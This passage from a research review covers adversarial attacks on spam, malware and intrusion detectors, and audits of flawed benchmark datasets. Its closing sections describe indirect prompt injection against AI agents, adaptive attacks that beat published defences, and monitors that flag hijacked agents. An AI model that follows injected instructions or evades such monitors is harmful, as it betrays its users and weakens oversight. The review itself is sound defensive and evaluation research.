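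The more realistic order of moves depends on what spammers can find out. Brückner and colleagues call the Stackelberg model somewhat pessimistic because email providers don't publish full details of their filters. They consider simultaneous moves a better fit where the provider can add every attack to the training data and update the filter. According to *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), a leader generally does better by committing than by moving simultaneously if the follower responds rationally, so a provider may also benefit from going first.

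Like Dritsoula and colleagues, Brückner and Scheffer consider worst-case models too pessimistic about attackers' aims. In one of their 2009 tests, the provider paid to store each message it didn't delete as spam, in proportion to the message's size, while the spammer cared equally about every spam message. For almost any share of legitimate mail delivered, the Nash filter had the lowest storage costs. The worst-case filter could not account for the difference in costs.

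### Tests on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer compared the models on four dated collections of 75,000 to 170,000 emails each. In each collection, they trained every filter on samples from the oldest 4,000 messages and tested it on the rest, divided by date into 20 batches. A method won a batch if its F1 score was significantly higher than the other method's. The table shows wins and losses over all 80 batches, with ties left out.

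| Filter | Against an ordinary SVM | Against ordinary logistic regression | Against Stackelberg with logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | 69–6 | 57–5 | |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 54–6 | 48–6 | 10–23 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss | 50–8 | 29–0 | 9–48 |
| Simultaneous moves (Nash) | 72–0 | 72–0 | 14–16 |
| Earlier worst-case SVM | 64–2 | 41–3 | 18–30 |

All five methods beat ordinary training. The Stackelberg filter with logistic loss won more batches than it lost against every rival, but its 16 wins to 14 over the Nash filter are too close to show a real difference, and the Nash filter never lost to ordinary training. The tests therefore don't settle which order of moves is the better assumption. They provide stronger evidence against assuming the worst case, because the Stackelberg filter with worst-case loss won only 2 batches against the Nash filter and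 lost 57. But the 80 results aren't independent, because each filter was tested on all 20 batches from a collection after training on the same few samples.

The gains almost disappeared on one collection, TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, while the others cover roughly three to seven years. Brückner and Scheffer believe that spam hardly changed in such a short period, so the game-based filters had little to anticipate. This is plausible, but TREC 2007 may differ from the other collections in other ways.

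A lower effective threshold could explain some of the wins measured by F1, but not the 2009 results, which used AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. In the 2009 results, the Nash and worst-case filters also beat ordinary training on two other collections, although the differences were small because every method's AUROC was about 0.98 or higher.

None of the spammers in these collections had faced the filters being tested. Their spam changed because they were responding to other filters or advertising new products. The wins show that training against a simulated spammer can prepare a filter for years of real change in spam, but they don't measure how well the filter would work against spammers who respond to it.

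Brückner and colleagues studied that question by simulating the sender's response. The table gives the average F1 of ordinary logistic regression and its Nash version when the sender changes nothing and when the sender plays the equilibrium strategy.

| Collection | Ordinary, no response | Nash, no response | Ordinary, response | Nash, response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
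| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the email provider's data, the Nash filter's F1 was 3.3 points lower if the sender did nothing and only 1.3 points higher if the sender responded. Its average F1 is therefore higher there only if the chance of a response is above about 72%. On the mailing lists, the threshold is 14%.

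### Known costs, a known filter and a rational sender

The models need a value for $\rho$, which represents how hard it is for the sender to change a message, and past mail may not be enough to estimate it. Brückner and colleagues tried to choose $\rho$ using 2,000 messages that were newer than the training data. Changing $\rho$ barely affected F1 on those messages, but it did affect F1 on the later test messages. They concluded that $\rho$ is hard to estimate without labelled mail sent after the sender has responded to the filter, or some other knowledge of the sender.

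Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, replace known costs with a probability distribution. They simulate many spammers with different gains, costs and beliefs about the filter, and find the best disguise for each. The share of simulated spammers who would turn $x$ into $x'$ then becomes a weight in the filter's calculation:

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam}) = \sum_x P(x\to x')\,P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

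This can close the loophole in the earlier example. If half of the simulated spammers pad their messages, the original wording makes up 5% of spam and the padded wording 5.1%. The odds of spam are about 10 to 1 for both, so the filter blocks both. The provider still has to choose the distributions, including one for what spammers believe about the filter. Those beliefs depend on what spammers think the provider believes about them. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping this regress when there is no more information to use.

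Another questionable assumption is that the sender has a single best response. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) dropped it in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* and reported more accurate predictions than the 2011 model on later spam and fake reviews. In a 2025 study, Benfield and colleagues limited how far the simulated spammer could move a message and found that too much freedom made the filter worse. They tried minimum cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and the loosest limit, 0.9, consistently gave the worst typical results. Letting the simulated spammer alter ten messages instead of one or two helped in some test years and hurt in others.

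The 2025 study also found that filters trained this way beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year, but the comparison uses whichever of several settings produced the best filter for each year, which probably overstates the method's advantage. The dates in the yearly tests may also be unreliable, because Benfield and colleagues used spam from the standard TREC collections. Brückner and Scheffer avoided those collections in 2009 because the spam in them had fabricated delivery dates.

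Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, criticised Dalvi and colleagues for assuming that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, when real spammers have to learn about it from experience and experiments. They therefore studied a spammer who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. For filters that add up a weight for each word, they proved that if all changes are equally undesirable to the spammer, he can find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the smallest one possible. The number of test messages required grows only moderately with the number of words.

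Lowd and Meek also tested this search on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the search could get started, more than half of the disguises it found needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% extra. It failed to get started in 16% of attempts on one filter and 28% on the other, and it typically needed thousands of test messages or many more. Assuming that spammers know the filter therefore overstates their knowledge, but it is often nearly right about how well they can evade a fixed filter that they can test freely. Lowd and Meek did not determine whether what spammers learn this way would remain useful against a filter that the provider often retrains.

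The assumption of a rational sender is harder to check. Brückner and Scheffer acknowledge that the Nash filter can do worse than a worst-case filter against a spammer who harms the provider at a personal loss. A sender can also mislead a provider that tries to learn the sender's costs from the sender's responses. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* studies this deception and concludes that learning which strategy to commit to in this way is insecure. The spam experiments don't measure how real spammers choose their disguises. The 32 word changes per message, for example, are the model's prediction.

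### Small samples and rare attacks

The game-based filters had their largest advantage when training data were scarce. Brückner and Scheffer varied the training set from 50 to 3,200 messages on the email provider's collection. Most game-based filters clearly beat ordinary training on the small sets, but the gap narrowed as the sets grew. Brückner and colleagues found the same pattern for the Nash filters, which took up to 150 times as long to train. This is encouraging for security teams with few recorded attacks, though other ways of stabilising a filter trained on little data might provide some of the same benefit.

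However, these studies don't test what happens when attacks are rare. In the main comparisons, every training sample had 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, and even in Ling-Spam one message in six was spam. When spam is that common, a modest rise in false alarms hardly affects F1. Suppose that widening the margin for spam doubles a filter's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, with recall at 90%. Precision falls from 99.9% to 99.8% if half of all messages are spam, but from about 8% to 4% if only 1 in 10,000 is.

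## Experiments with hardened detectors and new attacks

The spam experiments mostly calculate the attacker's response from assumed costs. For more complicated detectors, researchers instead search for altered attacks that the detectors miss, then train the detectors on those attacks. Most of this work is on malware. Its main measures are robust accuracy (the share of altered attacks that the detector still catches) and attack success rate (the share that it misses).

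### The training loop

In each round of adversarial training, researchers add the altered attacks they have found to the training data, still labelled as attacks. They then retrain the detector and search again for attacks that the new version misses.

In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) proved that if this loop converges, its training loss is an upper bound on the loss that attackers can cause. They add the ordinary loss on benign cases to the loss on each attack after the attacker has responded to the detector. This is similar to robust risk, but with a modelled attacker in place of the worst case. The loop has converged when the search finds no new altered attacks. The training data then contains every response to the current detector, along with older versions that attackers would no longer use, which can only add to the training loss. The guarantee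 covers only the kind of attacker that the search imitates. Li and Vorobeychik also warn that adding one batch of altered attacks and retraining once gives little robustness.

New attacks get harder to find as the detector improves. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of attacking and hardening Android malware detectors. With a fixed amount of searching per round, the number of new attacks they found fell sharply after five rounds. They kept finding new attacks by doubling the search effort every five rounds.

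### Altered programs and altered feature vectors

An image with slightly altered pixels is still an image, but a malware detector represents a program as a list of features, and an altered list may not correspond to any program. In the Android detectors that McFadden and colleagues studied, each feature is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. An attacker can change a no to a yes by adding code. Changing a yes to a no may mean removing the part that makes the app harmful, which would make it useless to the attacker. A search that changes features freely can therefore find "attacks" that no attacker could use, and training the detector on them means training it on the wrong manipulation set.

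Searching over working programs is slow. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a detector that reads a report of what a program did during 150 seconds on an isolated machine. They estimated that one full training session would take about seven years if they reran every altered program. Instead, they edited the reports directly, using rules meant to allow only reports that a working program could produce, and training took about 45 hours. Defenders can do this because they need only the report, while an attacker needs a program that runs. The results depend on the rules being correct, and the researchers checked the rules by hand on only a few programs.

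### Hardening part of an antivirus product

The detector in that study is part of a well-known commercial antivirus product. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained and tested it on 26,200 Windows programs, of which 17,600 were malware from three families. Their simulated attacker could add entries to a report and replace most kinds of entry, but could not remove any. The attacker could make up to 1,000 changes in one test and 2,000 in another. Both limits are generous, since the average report has about 1,000 entries.

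| Training | Attack success, 1,000 changes | Attack success, 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial, features changed freely | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Adversarial, permitted changes only | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Training on freely changed features barely helped, while a detector trained on permitted changes stopped nearly every attack. The researchers tested the finished detector against a newly trained simulated attacker, which is a stricter test than reusing attacks from the training loop. But this attacker could make only the same permitted changes, and a better search might still find a successful attack among them.

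Even with 99.1% accuracy, the detector could raise many false alerts. If the test set had the same mix of benign and malicious programs as the whole collection, and every error was a false alert, the false-positive rate would be 2.7%. The benign programs also came from a different source than the malware, which may have made the two easier to tell apart.

Some earlier attempts at hardening produced far more false positives, too many for the detector to be usable however robust it was. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes one attempt on a public malware collection that raised the false-positive rate to as much as 85%, and another on Android malware that raised it to 67%.

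### Attacks that were not used in training

Real attackers may not use the attack a defender trained against. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, tested whether robustness to one attack carries over to another. One of their data sets has about 150,000 Android apps from 2016 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They described each app either by 10,000 features, most of them absent from any given app, or by a denser set of 379.

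The experiments used two realistic attacks: PK-Greedy, which requires full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which does not. They also included training on JSMA, which changes features without checking whether a working app could have them. The table gives results for a neural network. The gains are the percentage points that adversarial training added to robust accuracy, measured on 1,000 malicious apps that the detector had caught before they were altered.

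| Features | Attack used in training | Most features changed | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid | F1 on unaltered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | PK-Greedy | 50 | 63.6 | 0.3 | 89.1% |
| 10,000 | EvadeDroid | 80 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 90.4% |
| 10,000 | JSMA | 50 | 59.3 | 48.4 | 89.0% |
| 379 | PK-Greedy | 90 | 63.2 | 31.0 | 82.6% |
| 379 | EvadeDroid | 50 | 86.0 | 84.8 | 82.3% |

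With 10,000 features, training against PK-Greedy protected well against PK-Greedy but gave almost no protection against EvadeDroid. A large improvement was possible, since training on JSMA with the same limit added 48.4 points. With 379 features, robustness transferred much better. Bostani and colleagues found that training against one attack helps against a new one when both change many of the same features, which is more likely when there are fewer features to change.

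Hardening hardly changed the neural network's F1, which was originally 88.9% with 10,000 features and 82.8% with 379. The small differences may be noise, since most of these results come from single runs. Simpler detectors could lose much more F1. With 379 features, training a linear detector on freely changed features raised its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy by 74.9 points but cut its F1 from 71.3% to 51.8%.

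These results complicate the advice of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, who recommend training on all the changes that attackers could make and only those. JSMA makes changes that attackers couldn't, yet training on it gave robustness that carried over to new attacks better than training on PK-Greedy did. One explanation is that a realistic attack can make the same few changes every time, so a detector trained on it learns to resist little else.

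McFadden and colleagues tested this idea on seven detectors, using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. They hardened each detector against one of two attacks. APG is a fixed procedure that tends to reuse a small set of changes. REPLICANT learns by trial and error, so it produces more varied attacks as it learns. Both attacks could query the detector without limit and use its scores.

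| Attack used in training | Success of REPLICANT | Success of APG | F1 on unaltered apps, first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3% |

Training on REPLICANT, the more varied attack, gave better average protection even against APG, which those detectors had not been trained on. However, one neural network hardened against REPLICANT still missed 51.2% of APG's attacks. Recall on all malware would be lower than the table's figures, because every test attack was made from malware that all the detectors caught in its original form.

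Training against REPLICANT lowered average F1 in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%. This drop could matter more where malware is rarer. If precision and recall were equal in that test, the false-positive rate rose from about 2.2% to 2.8%. With malware in 1 app in 1,000, precision would then fall from about 3.6% to 2.6%, and both figures are too low for either detector to be practical on its own.

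### When attackers gain new techniques

In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the available changes. When the attacker was limited to the same half, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time. They then gave the attacker the other half in stages, which raised its success rate to 91.3%. For detectors hardened against APG, REPLICANT's success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. Hardening with half of the changes therefore left almost no protection once the attacker could use the rest.

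They also studied what happens when a team keeps retraining on new malware. Each month, the detectors learned from 400 newly labelled apps.

| Detector | Average F1 over three years | Success of a fixed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, never updated | 26.7% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary, updated monthly | 49.8% | 98.2% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Hardened, updated monthly | 47.9% | 19.4% |
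| Hardened, updated monthly with altered versions of new malware | 49.0% | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates helped the detectors keep up with drift but did little to stop evasion. They also made hardened detectors less robust, unless the updates included altered attacks. A team that hardens a detector once and then returns to its usual retraining may lose much of the benefit without noticing, because F1 on unaltered apps will improve.

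The attacker in this table used a fixed strategy and never learned from the updated detectors. Against hardened detectors that were never updated, this attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time, while new attackers trained against the hardened detectors in the earlier test succeeded 9.9% of the time. The 0.6% in the last row therefore probably understates the success rate of an attacker who adapts.

### Adversarial training when one class is rare

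About 10% of the apps in the REPLICANT data are malware, which amounts to more than 20,000 malicious apps. Many security teams have far fewer attacks to train on. The clearest experiments on adversarial training with a rare class use images.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, used ten classes of small photographs, with 5,000 training images for each of five classes and 50 for each of the other five. Average accuracy on the common classes was about twice that on the rare ones with ordinary training, and about 16 times that on the rare ones with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network never recognised three of the rare classes, even in unaltered images.

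They then trained a network to distinguish cats from horses, using 5,000 images of one and 50 of the other. When all images counted equally, the adversarially trained network got every common image right and every rare one wrong. When each rare image counted 150 times as much, accuracy on the rare class rose to about 60%, but accuracy on the common class fell from 100% to 60%. On altered images, accuracy on both classes was about 50%, no better than chance. With ordinary training, weighting the rare images heavily reduced accuracy on the common class only slightly.

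Wang and colleagues explain this by how well the classes separate. In their simplified model, every feature averages $\eta$ in one class and $-\eta$ in the other, with variance $\sigma^2$. They define separability as $S=\eta/\sigma^2$. If the common class is $K$ times as frequent and each rare case has a weight of $\rho$, the best threshold lies away from the midpoint between the classes by a distance proportional to

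$$\frac{|\log(\rho/K)|}{S}$$

Without weights, $\rho$ is 1, and when $S$ is small the threshold moves so far towards the rare class that the detector misses nearly all rare cases. A weight of $\rho=K$ brings the threshold back to the midpoint, but if the classes overlap there, many common cases are misclassified as rare. When the classes are far apart, few cases lie near the midpoint, so the weight does little harm.

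The proof covers ordinary training on overlapping classes, but an adversary creates overlap in the same model. If the adversary can shift every feature by $\epsilon$ towards the other class, the two class averages effectively become $\eta-\epsilon$ and $-(\eta-\epsilon)$. With $\eta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, studied adversarial training on long-tailed data, where a few classes have most of the examples. They identify two problems. The common classes dominate the training loss, and the altered examples can change sharply from one round to the next, so the distribution the network trains on keeps shifting. They address both by allowing larger changes to examples from rare classes and smaller changes to those from common classes, and by adjusting the size of the changes as training proceeds.

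Larger changes to the rare class during training move the boundary away from it, much as a class weight does, but they can also change which features the detector relies on. Zhang and colleagues studied a model with some features that an adversary can reverse on average and others that it can't. They proved that training changes of a suitable size never reduce the weight on the features the adversary can't reverse or increase the weight on those it can. In the earlier two-sign example, the detector would rely less on sign A and more on sign B, which class weights could not achieve. Zhang and colleagues also report that their method improved both robustness and the balance between classes on image benchmarks.

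One problem is probably less severe in security than the image results suggest. Wang and colleagues altered images of both classes, while the malware studies altered only malware. In the example above, shifting only the attacks shrinks the gap from 2 to 1.5, whereas shifting both classes shrinks it to 1. Leaving benign cases unaltered is also an extreme version of the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose.

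Other differences make security harder. An altered image has to stay close to the original, but altered malware only has to work, so attackers may be able to change much more. Attacks can also be far rarer than 1 in 100. And because real traffic is nearly all benign, even a small part of the accuracy loss that Wang and colleagues saw in the common class would cause too many false alarms.

Adversarial training seems to work on both images and malware. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences on malware and found that most of those adapted from image classification worked poorly, with adversarial training as the exception. But we can't predict from the image experiments how much accuracy a detector would lose with 50 known attacks and a million benign cases. None of the three recent malware studies tested such a severe imbalance,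 since malware made up at least about 10% of their data.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses attacks that somebody prepared without seeing how the defence responds, such as the replayed attacks used to test Reflection AI's misuse probe. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the results of each attempt and revises the attack.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for seven defences against indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other data that an AI agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Some of the defences are detectors that flag suspicious text. Others change how the agent receives the data or train its model to ignore such instructions.

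For each defence, the researchers recorded the success rate of the most effective attack. With Qwen3-4B as the agent's model, the average across defences rose from 21.7% in fixed tests to 41.8% in adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Few attacks succeeded against the best defences in fixed tests, but adaptive attacks on those same defences succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Fixed test results could therefore badly mislead an operator choosing a defence.

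The size of the gap is uncertain, because the two tests used different sets of cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, because adaptive attacks take more resources to run. They picked those 40 from cases that were already vulnerable, which would raise the success rate even if the attacks were no better. The sample is also small, so a success rate of 50.0% is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 66%. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap comes from adaptation.

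The direction of the result is more certain, because it agrees with other evidence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks could defeat most of twelve published defences for language models, many of which had done well in their original tests.

He and colleagues also trained a defence, using a simulated attacker rewarded for variety as well as success. The agent learns to check whether each action follows from the user's request, instead of judging whether the data look like an attack. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. As with REPLICANT, training on varied attacks seems to help, though here the new way of checking actions may account for some of the improvement. A stronger adaptive attack than these six might succeed more often.

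## What audits of detector tests have found

A detector can do much worse in use than in its published test, even if no attacker adapts to it, because the test may be faulty. Researchers who re-examined published tests found wrong labels, attacks drawn from different sources than the benign cases, and far higher shares of attacks than most operators would see.

### Errors in standard collections of network traffic

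Intrusion researchers have long relied on a few public datasets of staged traffic. One of the earliest, KDD-Cup99, came out in 1999. According to *Network Intrusion Detection*, a review pointed out problems with it in 2000, another study analysed them further in 2009, and a revised version, NSL-KDD, fixed some of them. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) excluded both versions from its audit because they derive from a DARPA dataset that researchers have long known to be faulty.

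The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released CICIDS2017 to address the problems with older collections. It contains about 2.8 million flows, each meant to summarise one network connection. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen found errors at nearly every step of how the institute had made it. The program that divided the traffic into flows treated a connection as over when one side finished sending, without waiting for the other side to finish. The connection's last few packets then became a separate flow with the same label as the rest. These fragments made up 25.9% of the data set.

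The labels were also too broad, because they marked every flow between the attacker's and the victim's computers during an attack as part of the attack, even if the attacker sent no data. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the flows and, in their tests, counted those without attacker data as benign. The table shows the effect on a random forest, a detector that combines many decision trees.

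| Attack | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Guessing website passwords | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The average F1, weighted by class size, was 0.99 both before and after the corrections because it depends mostly on the large classes. A researcher who looked only at this average would not have noticed the errors.

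On the original data, the detector had learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic. Two-thirds of the infected computers' attempts to reach their controller had failed, and the institute had labelled those attempts as attacks too. The rise to 0.99 doesn't prove that the corrected detector would recognise a botnet elsewhere. The correction moved the most confusing flows out of the attack class, and the detector then relied partly on the absence of signs of a failed connection. The SQL injection score means little because the test set had only three such flows.

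Other researchers kept finding errors. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) describes a later version that fixed mislabelled port scans and duplicated traffic. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the search to the larger 2018 successor. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) says users of the two collections have also reported inconsistent timestamps and outdated attack tools. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) says other collections made with the same program may have similar flaws. Gupta and colleagues took their drifting traffic from the 2017 and 2018 collections, so such errors may explain some of the drift they measured.

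Cleaning the data leaves very few examples of some attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) removed duplicates and flows with contradictory labels from a corrected release. Of the 1.7 million remaining flows, 104 were web attacks, 36 were infiltrations and 11 exploited the Heartbleed flaw. The study dropped infiltration and Heartbleed and tested on 32 web attacks. Even a detector that caught all 32 could still have a true miss rate of about 9%.

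Staged traffic can also lack variety, even when its labels are correct. Flood and colleagues found design problems in all seven traffic collections they examined. In CICIDS2017, every denial-of-service attack targeted the same web page. In 97% of these attack flows, the server sent back a number of bytes within 1% of 11,595, an amount that never occurred in benign traffic. LUCID, a published neural network that used 100 features, had an F1 of 0.997 on this traffic. Flood and colleagues matched that score with a random forest that used three features.

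They also retested CADE, a method for spotting unfamiliar attacks, on the 2018 collection. Its F1 for infiltration attacks was almost 1.00 with the timestamp but 0.05 without it, because the attacks occurred in short periods and the time alone identified them. On a corrected version of the data, the infiltration score stayed above 0.99 without the timestamp, but the score for password guessing fell from 0.50 to zero.

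Tests of evasion can have the same weakness. In the UNSW-NB15 collection, a few by-products of the staged network separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues changed only features of this kind and evaded every model they tried, including some that often withstood a published evasion method. An evasion method's success on these data is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a real network. Flood and colleagues also reviewed 38 papers that used the seven collections and found that very few of the researchers had examined the raw traffic.

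### Common mistakes in security papers

Similar problems also occur outside network traffic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper and decided unclear cases in its favor.

Every paper had at least three of the mistakes. In 90% of the papers, at least some of the data did not represent the real problem well. In 73%, training used information that a detector would not have in practice, such as data from the future. More than half had an unsuitable model of the attacker, more than half tested only in a laboratory, and more than half used an unsuitable performance measure. The papers discussed only 22% of the mistakes that the reviewers found.

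The percentages may not hold for security research in general, because Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples instead of drawing them at random. Some of the problems are also unavoidable, such as having to simulate an attack that would be unethical to carry out. But of the 135 authors Arp and colleagues contacted, all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the problems.

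Arp and colleagues repeated several experiments to see how much such mistakes matter. In one, they trained DREBIN, a detector of Android malware, on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. Recall was 96.4%. When they took the malicious apps from Google Play too, recall fell to 84.6%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The address play.google.com had been one of the five strongest signs of a benign app, so the detector had partly learned which store an app came from. A detector trained on a malware feed and benign files from elsewhere could likewise learn to recognize the source of a file.

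Another experiment used two hours of traffic from a small network that the Mirai botnet infected during that time. Kitsune, a detector built from neural networks, caught 88.2% of the malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6%. The staged infection was so conspicuous that the test could not show a need for a more complicated detector, though Arp and colleagues don't suggest that the counting rule would catch Mirai in practice.

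A follow-up, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models in security. It checked for nine mistakes and again found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the mistakes found. The two audits used different lists, so they don't show whether standards have risen or fallen. Evertz and colleagues could mark a problem as likely without proof, for example when a test set had been public before a model's training data were collected. In one experiment, adding 20% of the test data to a model's fine-tuning data raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11.

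### Time order and the share of malware

Even correctly labelled data can give misleading results if researchers split it badly into training and test sets. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Researchers usually split the apps at random, train the detector on one part and test it on the rest. Malware comes in families of related programs, so a random split puts examples of almost every family in the training data. A detector in use has to deal with families that appeared after its training.

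Pendlebury and colleagues compared random splits with training detectors on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from 2015 and 2016. They also varied the share of malware. The table gives the F1 of DREBIN and of MaMaDroid, another published detector, with the same share of malware in training and testing. The last column gives the F1 of a program that flags every app.

| Split | Share of malware | DREBIN | MaMaDroid | Flagging every app |
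|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| By date | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| By date | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

When 90% of the test apps are malware, both detectors score about the same on future apps as flagging everything would, which is high enough to make them appear to work well. With 10% malware, which Pendlebury and colleagues consider realistic for Android, their scores clearly decline over time. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 in a test with 86% malware.

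Another mistake is to collect benign and malicious apps from different periods. A detector can then learn which Android functions were available in each period instead of what malware does. The mismatch in periods raised MaMaDroid's F1 from 0.32 to 0.65 in tests with 10% malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a fair test. All training apps must be older than the test apps, benign and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the test must have a realistic share of malware. Engineers can still change the share in the training data. The conditions can also change which detector looks best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score but the lowest average over the two test years. A neural network that had performed about as well as DREBIN in random splits averaged 0.64, against 0.58 for DREBIN.

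The time-ordered test is still easier than real use in one respect. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, about 13% of the source collection, because it was unclear whether they were malicious. These apps are probably among the hardest to classify. The test also can't show how much of the decline came from malware authors evading detection and how much from ordinary changes in Android apps.

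Retraining doesn't fully solve the problem. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining. In McFadden and colleagues' experiments, monthly updates only partly offset the decline in performance.

### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

The most detailed recent audit concerns AI agents hijacked through indirect prompt injection. A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, for example by sending an email or making a payment, so a detector can check the record of its tool calls for signs of hijacking. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors and related tools.

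Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations, which they found through targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed some. In test sets that contained both normal cases and anomalies, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. None of the evaluations varied this share to see how the results would change. Six did not test the detector on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five did so only partially. Only one tested the detector against attackers who adapt to it.

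Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. The simplest detector uses only general features of behaviour, such as the number of tool calls. A second adds the names of the tools, and a third reads the calls in sequence. A fourth reads the full text of the session, including any injected instructions. They set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data.

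They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. Its input includes the request and the agent's actions but not the data that the tools return, so it never contains the injected instructions. The version in the table uses Llama 3.3 70B and Meta's rule for raising an alert. The last column gives the precision, calculated with Bayes' rule, if 2% of sessions are hijacked.

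| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence of calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | At least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.879, the detector would catch about 15 of the 20 hijacks in 1,000 sessions and raise 188 false alerts. That example assumes that 2% of sessions are hijacked, but nobody knows the true share. If it were 0.1%, only 0.4% of the detector's alerts would be correct.

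### Benign cases that resemble attacks

Precision also depends on which benign cases a test includes. A hard negative is a benign case that resembles an attack. For example, a user may really want an agent to send money to a new account, which is also what a hijacker might make it do. The detector that uses behaviour and tool names flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. If a share $h$ of the benign sessions are hard negatives, its overall false-positive rate is

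$$f = (1-h)\times 0.118 + h\times 0.387$$

In the main test, 27% of the benign sessions were hard negatives, which gives the 19.2% in the table and a precision of 0.076. At the same prevalence, precision would be 0.117 if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. The detector, its threshold and the attacks are the same for all three figures, so a precision figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers describe the benign sessions.

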